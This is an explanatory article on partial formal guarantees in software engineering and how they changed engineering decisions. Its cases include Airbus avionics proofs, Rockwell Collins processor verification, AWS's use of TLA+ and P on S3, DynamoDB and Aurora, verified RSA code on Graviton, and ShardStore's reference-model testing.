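# Partial Formal Guarantees and the Engineering Decisions They Changed

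## What is a partial formal guarantee, and when has it changed a decision?

A partial formal guarantee is a mathematically precise claim, checked by a software tool, about some properties or some parts of a system. For example, the claim could be that a program never divides by zero, or that no sequence of crashes and restarts makes a storage protocol lose data. Neither claim implies that the whole system works.

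The claims come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that describes software and hardware in mathematical notation and reasons about the description, usually by machine. Makers of aircraft, microprocessors and railway signals have long used these methods, and *Formal methods in industry* (ter Beek, 2024) also covers industrial projects outside safety-critical work. Complete guarantees are much rarer. In 2009, engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program meets its requirements, although Airbus had been proving things about parts of such programs for seven years (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*).

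### Basic terms

A specification is a precise statement of what a system may or must do. The specification for a program that runs a lending library might require that no copy of a book is on loan to two people at once. This is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example that anyone who requests a book eventually gets a chance to borrow it. A specification normally needs both kinds, since a library that never lends anything satisfies every safety property.

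In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property P if all its runs lie in P. P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite stretch that no continuation can turn into a run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program halts with the right answer" splits into "it never halts with a wrong answer" and "it halts". The split matters to tool builders because a finite stretch of a run can refute a safety claim, but refuting a liveness claim takes an infinite run.

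An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. In the library, copies on the shelf plus copies on loan always equal copies owned. To prove a safety property, the engineer finds an invariant, shows that it is true at the start and that each step preserves it, and then shows that the bad thing cannot occur while it holds.

Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a model or program for a violation. Suppose two librarians at different desks try to lend the last copy of a book at the same moment. A model checker tries every order in which their actions can interleave. If one order lends the book twice, the checker prints that sequence of steps, called a counterexample.

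A type system is a set of rules that sorts a program's values into kinds and rejects the program if it uses one kind where another belongs, such as by adding a borrower's name to a fine. Static analysis is broader and derives facts about a program from its text without running it. For example, it can detect that a search for a borrower may come back empty and that the next line reads a phone number from the result anyway. If a sound analysis reports no violation of a property, then none exists under the analysis's assumptions. The drawback is false alarms, which occur because the analysis uses an approximation of the program that includes some runs the real program can never make.

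Property-based testing runs the program on many generated inputs and checks a stated property on each. A tester could generate ten thousand random sequences of loans and returns and count the stock after each sequence. Often the property is that the program agrees with a reference model, a small, simple program that defines the correct behaviour. Here the model could keep a plain list of who has which book, and the tester would compare that list with the real database.

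A deductive proof is a machine-checked logical argument that code meets its specification on all inputs, for example that a function calculating late fines never returns a negative amount, whatever the dates. The tools that Souyris and colleagues describe first use the code and the desired result to compute the logical conditions that must hold for the result to follow. A theorem prover then tries to prove those conditions, usually with some help from a person.

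Refinement is the relation between a detailed system and a more abstract description that allows everything the detailed system does. A library website with caches and retries refines the plain list of loans if it never produces a loan history that the list would forbid. The American avionics maker Rockwell Collins proved a relation of this sort for a processor called the AAMP5, as its engineer Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, recounts. Each instruction I that a programmer sees runs inside the chip as a series of smaller steps i₁ to iₙ. If m is the chip's internal state and abs translates that state into the programmer's view, the proof obligation is

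abs(iₙ(…i₁(m)…)) = I(abs(m)).

Running the small steps and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then applying the instruction.

The trusted base of a guarantee is the set of parts and assumptions that the proof does not cover but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. It commonly includes the compiler, the processor and the specification. Airbus engineers worried about the compiler in particular, because a compiler bug can mean that a property proved for the source code does not hold for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft.

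### Four kinds of partiality

A partial formal guarantee covers only some of a program's properties. Airbus uses a static analyser called Astrée to prove that programs have no run-time errors, such as out-of-bounds array indices or floating-point division by zero. A program can pass that analysis and still give wrong answers. For example, a library's fine calculator could charge everyone double without a run-time error. The analysis can also miss rounding errors in a flight-control calculation, and Airbus engineers used a different analyser for those.

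A guarantee can be partial because it covers only some components. Miller found that every system his company examined had large portions built from yes/no values, short lists of named options and a few small integers, which model checkers handle well. One example was the window manager of a cockpit display system, the software that decides which panel shows which data, including after a component fails. Its five main parts had between 9.8 × 10⁹ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states each, and the engineers checked 563 properties of them. A guarantee about which panel shows which data doesn't establish that the airspeed shown is correct. Coverage was lower on the AAMP5, where proofs were finished for 11 of 209 instructions.

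A guarantee can also apply to a model instead of the code. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have checked designs this way since 2011, but Newcombe and colleagues (2015) write in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that "we do not know" whether the running code implements the checked design. Rockwell Collins compared model and code by hand for a later processor, the AAMP7G. Its engineers and evaluators from the US National Security Agency accounted for every line of trusted microcode and every line of the model that represented it. In another project, on the control surfaces of an unmanned aircraft, the company's model replaced floating-point numbers with scaled integers. This lost precision, so finding no errors in the model guaranteed nothing about the original. The engineers could still replay each reported error in a simulator to see whether it was real, and they corrected five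 design errors.

Finally, a guarantee can cover only a bounded set of cases. A model checker may check every behaviour of a library with three books and four borrowers and still miss a fault that needs a fifth borrower. For one intricate part of an Amazon database, the checker covered what Newcombe and colleagues call a "sufficiently large instance" of the system. The engineers' judgement that the result carries over to larger instances was probably a good one, but it was outside the guarantee. The check was also partial because it was run on a model and covered only one part of the algorithm.

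### Lightweight formal methods

*Lightweight formal methods*, a short essay by Jackson and Wing, gave the policy of deliberately seeking partial guarantees its name. The two computer scientists, then at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in April 1996 as part of *An Invitation to Formal Methods*, a round table by Bowen, Butler and colleagues. Jackson and Wing argued mainly from cost. Decades of work with interactive theorem provers had shown that a proof usually costs about ten times as much as the specification, and the specification alone often exceeded a project's budget. They thought that full verification was too expensive outside safety-critical work, and that industry would adopt only methods that paid off immediately.

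So Jackson and Wing proposed several sacrifices in exchange for automation. Specification languages should express less, because no tool can fully and automatically analyse a language that can express anything. Engineers should formalise only the details that are worth the effort, and should know before they start which risks a specification addresses and where it will be inadequate. The analysis should concentrate on detecting errors reliably rather than finding proofs. Large systems would then need many partial specifications that fit together, and Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to combine them.

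A partial analysis that finds no errors does not show that the design is free of them, so one could object that it amounts to testing. Jackson and Wing accepted this limitation but denied that it mattered much. They argued that testing's main problem is missing bugs that are there, because it samples a minute fraction of cases, while a model checker can exhaust an enormous number of states. A later experiment at Rockwell Collins, in which two separate teams examined the same flight-control logic for an unmanned aircraft, partly supports their view. The model-checking team found 12 errors and the testing team found none, although the testers spent almost 50% more time. Miller concedes that the testing was not comprehensive, so the contrast overstates the difference.

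The case for limiting a language's expressiveness has held up less well. Jackson's group built a small language called Alloy on the premise that lightweight use requires an unusually simple language suited to fully automatic analysis. *A Micromodularity Mechanism* (2001) restates that premise. Amazon's engineers tried Alloy but could not find a practical way to describe some of their data structures in it, so they moved to TLA+, a far more expressive language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. They feared that TLA+ was too expressive for any model checker to handle, but reported that they had always found a way to write what they meant in a form that could be checked. Their experience suggests that engineers can also get automatic analysis by being careful about how they use an expressive language.

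In *Micromodels of Software*, Jackson later distinguished between two kinds of lightweight method. He called type checking and static analysis "horizontal" because they give every part of a program the same attention. His own "micromodels" are tiny descriptions of only the tricky aspects of a design.

Verifying the AAMP5 took about 308 hours per verified instruction. The next processor took about 38 hours per instruction, partly because the engineers could reuse earlier work and partly because the chip was simpler and its designers had made it easy to verify.

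### What counts as a changed decision

A check is decision-relevant if its outcome can change which option the responsible people choose. Engineers have changed a decision because of a formal guarantee if they did at least one of the following:

- They corrected a design before building it. Rockwell Collins engineers removed 98 errors from early versions of the window-manager model.
- They shipped an optimisation that they would otherwise have rejected. Amazon's engineers removed or narrowed locks in ways they say they "would not have dared" without model checking.
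- They chose a different architecture or language, as Google's Android team did when it adopted Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors.
- They dropped or replaced a testing activity. Since 2002 Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code at a time, on some of its most critical software.
- They blocked a release. A check that must pass before a change or product may ship is a release gate, and at Google some analyser findings stop code from compiling at all.

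For every item, the test is whether the people involved would have acted differently without the check or with the opposite result. A clean result can change a decision as much as a counterexample can. A proof fails the test, however deep its mathematics, if it arrives after the product has shipped and nobody would recall the product whatever the proof showed.

It is hard to know what engineers would have decided without a guarantee, and the evidence varies in strength. The best evidence is a dated account by the engineers of what they changed and why, such as the 2015 Amazon article, because only the people who made a choice can describe the alternative they had in mind. However, the engineers who write such accounts tend to be champions of the method. The published record is also selective because, as Miller remarks, companies have less need than researchers to publicise their use of formal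 methods.

An artefact such as a rule, a standard or a certificate ranks next. Somebody had to approve it, and outsiders can inspect it, but it seldom records what would have happened otherwise. The Airbus case has support of both kinds. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) states in its abstract that proof replaced unit testing for a critical application on the A380 airliner. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems notes that DO-333, the avionics standard on formal methods, documents the replacement.

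Outcome statistics are even weaker evidence about decisions. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, but that share can fall because other flaws become more common, and Android had several defences besides the language. The weakest evidence is an unsupported claim of benefit. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) calls the company's approach to correctness a "force multiplier" that speeds up development, but gives readers no way to check this. The same article also reports that modelling the Aurora database's commit protocol let engineers reduce it from two network round trips to one and a half. The ranking therefore applies to individual claims, since a single document can contain very good and very poor ones.

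### Why a list of bugs is not enough

Reports on formal methods usually count the bugs a tool found, which is easy to do but is weak evidence that the tool changed a decision. In May 2009 hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on the warnings of FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), they reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Many of the rest were real bugs but not important enough to fix. Ayewah and Pugh (2010), in *The Google FindBugs fixit*, add that few of the issues seemed to cause serious problems in production.

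Even for bugs worth fixing, whether engineers act on a report depends on more than the tool's accuracy. When Facebook's analysts sent developers a list of findings from nightly runs, the developers fixed almost none of them. When the same analysis, with the same rate of false alarms, reported its findings during code review, developers fixed over 70% of them, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). A count of the bugs found would not have shown this difference.

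Of the 12 errors that model checking found in the unmanned aircraft's logic, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, rated six as too minor to affect the safety of flight. It put four at severity 3 and two at severity 4, on a scale where only severities 1 and 2 can affect flight safety. One error was redundant, and three concerned requirements that the software did not yet implement. The remaining two led Lockheed Martin to change the requirements themselves, and are the clearest signs of a changed decision in the set.

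A proof can also change a decision without uncovering a bug. The proof about the AAMP7G processor showed that data in one partition depends only on partitions with permission to interact with it, and Miller mentions no bug that it uncovered. The National Security Agency's evaluators reran the proof themselves on a trusted copy of the theorem prover. In May 2005, largely because of this proof, the processor received a certificate to handle unclassified and top-secret material at the same time. Rockwell Collins went on to build several security products around it.

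## What did Amazon's engineers do differently after checking their designs?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, keeps several copies of its customers' data on different machines so that no single crash can destroy it. The copies must agree even when machines fail and messages arrive late or out of order. Engineers heavily reviewed and tested their designs for keeping the copies in agreement, but Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that subtle faults still got through. In 2011 some engineers began writing their designs in the language TLA+ and checking them with its model checker, TLC.

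### States and steps

A TLA+ specification describes a system with a set of variables, and a state gives each variable a value. The engineer writes one formula, by convention Init, for the states in which a run may start, and another, by convention Next, for the steps it may take. In Next, a prime marks the value that a variable has after the step, so x′ = x + 1 allows a step that raises x by one. Next is usually a list of alternatives joined by "or": a server sends a message, or a message arrives, or a server crashes. Engineers therefore describe failures in the same way as normal operation. The whole specification is

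Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

where vars stands for all the variables and □ means "always". A run satisfies the formula if it starts in a state that Init allows and if each step either satisfies Next or leaves every variable unchanged.

TLC starts from the states that Init allows and computes every state that a single step can reach from them. It repeats this for each new state, recording the states it has seen so that it never explores one twice, and tests the invariant in every new state. TLC normally finishes all the states at one distance from the start before it moves further out, so the first violation it finds comes with the shortest possible trace. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the invariant holds for the model at the size the engineer chose, such as three servers and two writes.

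Engineers who dislike formulas can write in PlusCal, a language that resembles ordinary pseudo-code and translates into TLA+ automatically.

### A write that disappears

Suppose a storage service has two servers. The primary answers clients, and the backup takes over if the primary crashes. A client sends one write. In the first version of the design, the primary stores the write, tells the client that it is safe, and sends a copy to the backup whenever convenient. Four variables are enough to describe this:

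- held: whether the primary has the write
- copy: whether the backup's copy is unsent, in transit or stored
- told: whether the primary has acknowledged the write to the client
- serving: which server answers clients

There are five kinds of step. Store sets held to yes. Send puts the copy in transit, and Arrive changes it from in transit to stored. Crash changes serving from primary to backup. The fifth step, Acknowledge, is

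serving = primary ∧ held = yes ∧ told = no ∧ told′ = yes

with the other three variables unchanged. The model assumes at most one crash. A crash of the backup cannot lose the write, because the primary still has it, so the model includes only a crash of the primary.

The invariant is that any server that answers clients has the write once the primary has acknowledged it (⇒ means "implies"):

told = yes ⇒ ((serving = primary ⇒ held = yes) ∧ (serving = backup ⇒ copy = stored)).

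This design has 14 reachable states, and two of them violate the invariant. The shortest trace to a violation has three steps:

| Step | held | copy | told | serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | no | unsent | no | primary |
| Store | yes | unsent | no | primary |
| Acknowledge | yes | unsent | yes | primary |
| Crash | yes | unsent | yes | backup |

The client believes that its write is safe, but the only copy is on a dead machine.

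The fix is to acknowledge the write only after the backup confirms storing it. In the model, the condition held = yes in Acknowledge becomes copy = stored. Ten states are now reachable, and none violates the invariant, because told can become yes only when both servers have the write, and no step removes it from either. The guarantee assumes a single crash, since a second could take down the promoted backup as well. It also covers only safety. If the backup crashes before it confirms, the primary waits forever and the client never gets an answer.

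The fix makes every write slower, because the client has to wait while a message travels to the backup and back. An engineer might therefore suggest that the primary acknowledge the write as soon as it has sent the copy. The condition becomes copy ≠ unsent, and a violation reappears after four steps: Store, Send, Acknowledge, Crash. After the crash, the backup answers clients while the copy is still on its way. If the network drops the message, the write is permanently lost.

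The faster design is safe under two assumptions. Every message the primary sends must arrive, even if the primary then crashes, and the backup must process all such messages before it serves anyone. To express the second assumption, the engineer lets Crash set serving to nobody and adds a step, Promote, that sets it to backup only if no copy is in transit. The model then has 16 reachable states and no violation. While nobody serves, the invariant holds trivially. After a crash, every acknowledged write is either in transit or stored on the backup, and since the backup serves only when nothing is in transit, it must have stored them all by then. Both assumptions are necessary. If messages can get lost, the sequence Store, Send, Acknowledge, Crash, Lose, Promote violates the invariant. If the backup can serve before it has processed every message, the sequence Store, Send, Acknowledge, Crash,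 Promote violates it too.

Real networks lose messages, and a backup cannot easily detect whether more are on their way. TLC cannot determine whether a given network is good enough, but the engineers now know exactly what the faster acknowledgement depends on. They can decide whether to build what it requires or keep waiting for the backup.

### Designs that had already passed review

By 2015, AWS engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues give details for six components from four of those systems: S3, which stores files; DynamoDB, a database; EBS, which provides virtual disks; and a lock manager, which stops two programs from changing the same thing at once.

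| System | Component | Lines, without comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | Three bugs, with traces of up to 35 steps |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | Three bugs |
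| Lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | One bug, and an aggressive optimisation verified |

Before learning TLA+, Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also ran long stress tests on real hardware and wrote informal proofs, which uncovered several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, running on ten machines with eight cores each, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data if other work happened in between. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps, and Rath was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found it. In a comment on *Challenges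 in Designing at Scale*, a post on his colleague James Hamilton's blog, Perspectives, he wrote that the bugs he found were very easy to fix once he could see the trace. After DynamoDB's launch, he used the same specification to check a new feature for moving data between data centres and corrected a bug in its first design.

Another engineer's case shows more clearly what would have happened without TLA+, because his team had already chosen a fix. Months of testing had exposed a bug in an algorithm that had passed several reviews, and the team had designed and reviewed a fix. The engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and TLC reproduced the bug in seconds. When he added the reviewed fix to the specification, TLC found a different sequence of steps that led to the same problem. A stronger fix passed the check. Without TLA+, the team would presumably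 have shipped the first fix, which did not work.

Engineers outside Amazon have also found bugs by checking their designs. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* reproduces an email from Jason Gustafson about Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. Gustafson's first fix to Kafka's replication protocol contained a subtle bug, which he doubts anyone would have caught until much later without model checking. Lamport also quotes the late Chuck Thacker, who worked with an intern to model the protocol that keeps memory consistent in Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console. They found a bug in the protocol. IBM, which supplied the chips, first said the bug could not happen. A couple of weeks later, it accepted that the bug was real and that its own tests would have missed it, and fixed the chip. Thacker thought that the original chips would have locked up after about four hours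 of use, and that Microsoft would almost certainly have missed its Christmas launch.

These checks covered only designs, so they could not catch errors in the code or slowdowns under overload. They were also limited to the properties that someone had written down. TLC missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers had not set it to check liveness.

### The cost of learning TLA+

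Engineers from entry level to principal learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some by studying on evenings and weekends. Newcombe and colleagues also report that managers had started to set aside engineering time for TLA+ in annual planning. If so, the early successes had changed both individual designs and how AWS used its engineers' time.

Later evidence makes the change look smaller. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, count more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code, but they call the use of TLA+ there sporadic and ad hoc. In their account, the typical user has a hard problem, learns TLA+ alone in less than a week, fixes the protocol and moves on. They also say the stories of quick learning may reflect survival bias, since engineers who gave up would have left no model.

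The practice lasted longer in DynamoDB's case, where model checking had become a routine part of changing the replication protocol. According to Amazon's 2022 paper on the database, which Markus quotes in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, engineers add any new feature that affects replication to the specification and model check it.

As formal methods spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive in TLA+. Brooker and Desai blame its resemblance to mathematics. Most programmers write instructions for one component at a time, whereas a TLA+ formula relates one state of the whole system to the next. AWS has therefore developed the language P since 2019, which Microsoft engineers had used for the USB drivers in Windows 8.

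In P, engineers describe each component as a state machine, a program that waits in a named state, reacts to a message and may then move to another state. As a state machine, the primary server in the example above would store an incoming write, send a copy to the backup and move to a state such as "waiting for backup", which it could leave only when the confirmation came. This way of thinking is familiar to AWS developers because they already build services that send each other messages. P's checker then looks for violations of the specification by exploring different orders of messages and failures, as P's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* explains. According to Microsoft's *P*, a P program can also compile into C, which TLA+ does not offer.

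### A new guarantee for S3

AWS used P in one of the largest changes it ever made to S3. Until December 2020, a program could occasionally get the old version of a file if it read the file just after another program had changed it. Customers who could not accept this built their own tracking systems on top of S3, and Netflix published one called s3mper.

S3 keeps a record about each file in a permanent store and holds recently used records in a faster cache. In rare cases, a write went through one part of the cache and a read through another, so the read could return an out-of-date record. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, describes the options in *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (All Things Distributed, 2021). The engineers considered bypassing the cache, which would have been simpler, but rejected this because it would have made S3 slower. They kept the cache and added a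 component called a witness, which is notified of every write. Before answering a read, the cache checks with the witness whether its record is out of date. If it is, S3 fetches the record from the permanent store.

The new protocol had to work for every possible order of reads and writes. Vogels notes that an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens several times a day in S3. According to P's *Case Studies*, the team modelled all the core protocols involved in the change. Brooker and Desai report that this removed several design bugs early and let the team ship risky optimisations. The team also wrote deductive proofs and applied model checking to runnable code. Altogether, verification took more work than the implementation.

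AWS then gave the stronger guarantee to all customers at no extra charge. Vogels doesn't say what the team would have done without the models, but he does say that ordinary tests were not enough for such a system, and the team spent more on verification than on building the feature. So without the models, the team would probably have chosen a slower design or a later launch.

S3's engineers also released changes more often after checking their designs. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, describes the change in AWS's *An unexpected discovery*. The team responsible for S3's index, the part that looks up files, used to release improvements three or four times a year because each release needed so much care. Its engineers then wrote a formal specification to track down a bug they had long been unable to explain. They found it, proved that no others of the same type remained,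 and began releasing every one to two months. Cook says the method gave them the confidence to do this, although other improvements to the team's work over the same period could also have contributed.

### Faster designs

Once a specification exists, engineers can try a faster design in it before they change the code. After fixing the two original bugs in S3's network algorithm, Fan Zhang added new features and optimisations to the specification, and TLC quickly showed that some of them would have introduced bugs. Hardware designers had already used TLC this way. *Checking Cache-Coherence Protocols with TLA+* (2003) reports that they tested protocol ideas within hours and avoided days of work on dead ends.

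Writing the specification sometimes gave engineers the idea for an optimisation. While translating another engineer's prose design for a replication system into TLA+, Chris Newcombe came to understand it well enough to propose a major change that radically reduced write latency. Other AWS engineers relaxed the rules about the order in which messages must arrive.

Brooker and Desai give a later example from Aurora, Amazon's relational database. When a transaction changes data on several machines, a commit protocol ensures that the change takes effect on all of them or on none. The standard method, two-phase commit, needs two network round trips, as *Cornus* (2021) notes. A coordinator asks each machine whether it is ready and waits for the replies, then sends out the decision and waits for confirmation. Modelling Aurora's protocol in P and TLA+ showed engineers how to save half a round trip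 without losing any safety property. If a message takes one millisecond each way, the network delay falls from four milliseconds to three. Brooker and Desai do not report the effect on customers or explain which message became unnecessary, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the improvement would have been to find by other means.

The best-measured optimisation involved a proof about code. RSA is a method of encryption and digital signature that spends much of its time multiplying very large numbers. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* describes how AWS researchers rewrote the signing code for Graviton2, a processor that Amazon designs. The chip can do about ten additions in the time of one multiplication, so the researchers used Karatsuba's algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications. It splits each number into a high and a low half and uses the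 identity

(aB + b)(cB + d) = acB² + ((a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd)B + bd

where B is a power of two. The school method needs the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba's needs only ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). The researchers also moved some of the remaining multiplications to a separate unit of the chip that runs in parallel.

Throughput rose from 299 to 541 signatures per second for 2,048-bit keys, from 95 to 127 for 3,072-bit keys, and from 42 to 81 (a 94% gain) for 4,096-bit keys.

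Hand-arranged machine code is easy to get wrong, so the researchers proved each function correct in HOL Light, an interactive theorem prover. For example, they proved that the function for multiplying two 256-bit numbers, a and b, leaves a × b in the output area of memory and changes nothing else except registers it is free to use. The proof assumes that the chip behaves like the researchers' model of it. It doesn't cover whether the running time could reveal a secret key. The researchers guard against that with coding rules and simpler checks.

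A program called SLOTHY had produced an even faster version of the researchers' code, with gains of up to 120%, by searching for the best order of instructions. AWS left this version out of its cryptographic library because the researchers had found the reordered code hard to verify. This is strong evidence that the proof affected what AWS shipped, since the company passed up a measured gain when it had no proof. AWS engineers later overcame the difficulty for a different algorithm, designed to resist quantum computers. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the engineers fully proved the correctness of code SLOTHY had arranged, and that this code ran 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on Graviton processors.

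### Was permission to optimise as important as finding bugs?

Sorted by the kind of decision, the main Amazon cases are as follows:

| Decision | Cases | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a design | DynamoDB's replication and data migration; S3's network algorithm; Munteanu's failed fix | The bug reaches customers |
| Adopt a faster or more ambitious design | S3's strong consistency; the lock manager; Aurora's commit protocol; RSA on Graviton2 | A slower design, or a longer review |
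| Hold a design back | Some of Zhang's optimisations; SLOTHY's version of RSA | Faulty or unproved code ships |
| Change a schedule | S3's index releases; time for TLA+ in annual plans | Rarer releases; less modelling |

None of these teams reported that it had stopped testing. Newcombe and colleagues call testing "absolutely necessary", and Vogels agrees.

Brooker and Desai present early removal of bugs and confidence to optimise as the two significant advantages of TLA+ at AWS. Brooker came to value the second gradually. He co-wrote the 2015 article and recalls in *Formal Methods* (Brooker, 2024) that his focus at the time was very much on correctness. He changed his view after talking to the lock-manager team about its optimisation. The "key insights" at the head of the 2015 article cover bugs, feasibility and routine use, but not optimisation. The article's table records ten bugs in original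 designs and only one verified optimisation.

A count of this kind is a poor measure of importance, since a single optimisation can speed up every request for years. The optimisations also have measurable effects, such as 81 signatures per second instead of 42, while nobody can measure how much data DynamoDB would have lost without the design checks. The benefits of optimisation are therefore easier to demonstrate, but not necessarily larger.

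It is also unclear how many of the optimisations needed a formal check. Engineers say they would not have dared to make some of them otherwise, and they are best placed to know. But Cook writes that before AWS used automated reasoning, optimisations to its cryptography often needed months of review, so without proofs AWS would probably have shipped some of the same improvements later. Cook also describes the engine that decides whether each request to AWS is allowed. AWS replaced it with a proved version and then optimised that version, rerunning the proofs after every change, until it was 50% faster than its predecessor. Some of the gain may have come from rewriting software that had evolved over 15 years.

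Some evidence from outside Amazon supports the claim. Lamport quotes engineers at the database company MongoDB, who found that model checking let them explore optimisations faster and more aggressively than they could by hand. But optimisation was not always the main benefit, even in Brooker's own projects. In the conference talk *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, Brooker (2024) quotes a 2020 paper he wrote with colleagues about one AWS system. They thought TLA+ had perhaps been most useful there as precise documentation.

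The record shows that checking designs gave engineers the confidence to optimise, but not that this benefit mattered as much as finding bugs. The two benefits are also hard to separate. Engineers had reason to trust TLC when it found no fault in the lock manager's optimisation because it had found faults in other optimisations, including some of Zhang's.

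## How can a specification keep up with code that changes every day?

When AWS engineers told colleagues about TLA+, the colleagues usually asked how they knew that the running code implemented the checked design. In 2015 the engineers answered that they did not know, and that they knew of no tool that could compare code with a specification for systems as large as theirs. They still thought the checks were worth having, because code that faithfully implements a flawed design has the same flaws.

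Even if a specification matches the code at launch, the next change to the code can break the match. A line-by-line comparison like Rockwell Collins's is feasible for a processor but not for cloud software that engineers change every day. Engineers at AWS, Microsoft and MongoDB have tried several ways to automate the comparison.

### ShardStore and its reference models

Each of S3's storage machines runs a program that records where data is stored on its hard disks. By 2021, AWS was gradually replacing that program with ShardStore, which was written in Rust and already held hundreds of petabytes of customer data. Engineers changed ShardStore often and deployed the changes worldwide. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe looking for checks that those engineers could maintain without a formal-methods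 expert.

ShardStore is a key-value store. Other parts of S3 give it a piece of a file with an identifier, the key, and later use the key to get the piece back. To find pieces quickly, ShardStore keeps an index called a log-structured merge tree. ShardStore collects new index entries in memory and writes them to disk in batches, which it later merges. An entry may be in memory, in a recent batch or in an old one, and background tasks keep moving it.

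None of this should matter to a program that uses the index. The program should get the same answers it would get from a hash map, the simple lookup table that comes with most programming languages. The index's reference model is therefore a hash map, and the basic property is that both hold the same keys with the same values after every operation.

That property is too strict in two situations. A crash may legitimately lose a write that had not yet reached the disk, while the hash map would still have it. And if several operations overlap, some may be half finished at the moment of comparison. Bornholt and colleagues therefore split the property into three:

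| Executions | What must hold | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time, no crashes | Same keys and values as the model after every operation | Property-based testing |
| One operation at a time, with crashes | Data that ShardStore had reported as safely on disk is readable after a restart | Property-based testing, with crashes among the generated operations |
| Overlapping operations, no crashes | The results are ones the model could give by doing the operations one at a time | The model checkers Loom and Shuttle |

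They found no effective automatic way to check crashes during overlapping operations, so they left that combination out.

For the first two kinds of execution, the testing tool generates random sequences of operations such as storing a value, reading one or rebooting. If the keys were completely random, almost every read would be for a key that was never stored, so the tool favours keys from earlier in the sequence. It also favours data sizes close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. AWS runs tens of millions of sequences before every deployment. When one fails, the tool looks for a shorter sequence that also fails, and in one case it cut 61 operations to six.

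The crash tests need a second property, because ShardStore could satisfy the first by never reporting any write as safely on disk. The second property requires ShardStore to report every write as safely on disk after a normal shutdown.

Loom tests overlapping operations by running every interleaving of the steps in small, critical pieces of code. A test of the whole program has at least tens of thousands of steps, far too many for Loom, so Shuttle runs a random selection of interleavings. A clean result from Shuttle is therefore much weaker evidence than one from Loom.

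### A bug that needed a coincidence

ShardStore writes data to disk in chunks, which it can append to a region of the disk but never overwrite. To reuse space, a background task called reclamation scans a region, copies the chunks still in use to another region and then resets the first one, which makes everything in it unreadable. Each chunk starts with a two-byte marker and a random identifier and ends with the same identifier. If the two identifiers differ, reclamation treats the chunk as damaged and moves on to the next.

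A developer was planning a change to reclamation when the random tests found this sequence:

1. ShardStore writes chunk A, which is slightly too long for its disk page. The last two bytes of A's closing identifier go onto the next page.
2. The machine crashes when only the first page has reached the disk. Nothing is wrong yet, because ShardStore had not reported A as safe.
3. After the restart, ShardStore writes chunk B from the start of the second page and reports it as safe. B's first two bytes are the marker.
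4. Reclamation reads A. Where the two lost bytes of the identifier used to be, it finds B's marker. By coincidence the lost bytes were the same as the marker, so the identifiers match and A looks intact.
5. Reclamation looks for the next chunk after the end of A, which is already two bytes into B. It never recognises B, so it doesn't copy it, and B is lost when the region is reset.

Two random bytes match the marker about once in 65,536 times, so hand-written tests would be unlikely to cover this case. The developer found the bug by running the checks locally, before submitting the change for review. S3 keeps copies on other machines, so the bug alone would not have lost a customer's file, but it would have caused extra repair work.

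### What the checks cost and what they changed

ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of code, and its reference models have only 450. The checks built around the models add another 8,422 lines, bringing the total to a fifth of the size of the implementation. Bornholt and colleagues compare this with fully verified storage systems, where the overhead was three to ten times the size of the code. Two formal-methods experts worked full time on the models and checks for nine months, and a third expert joined them for three months.

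The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production. Five concerned ordinary operation, five crashes and six overlapping operations. Most could have lost data or stored it incorrectly. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. A disagreement between a model and the code can come from an error in either.

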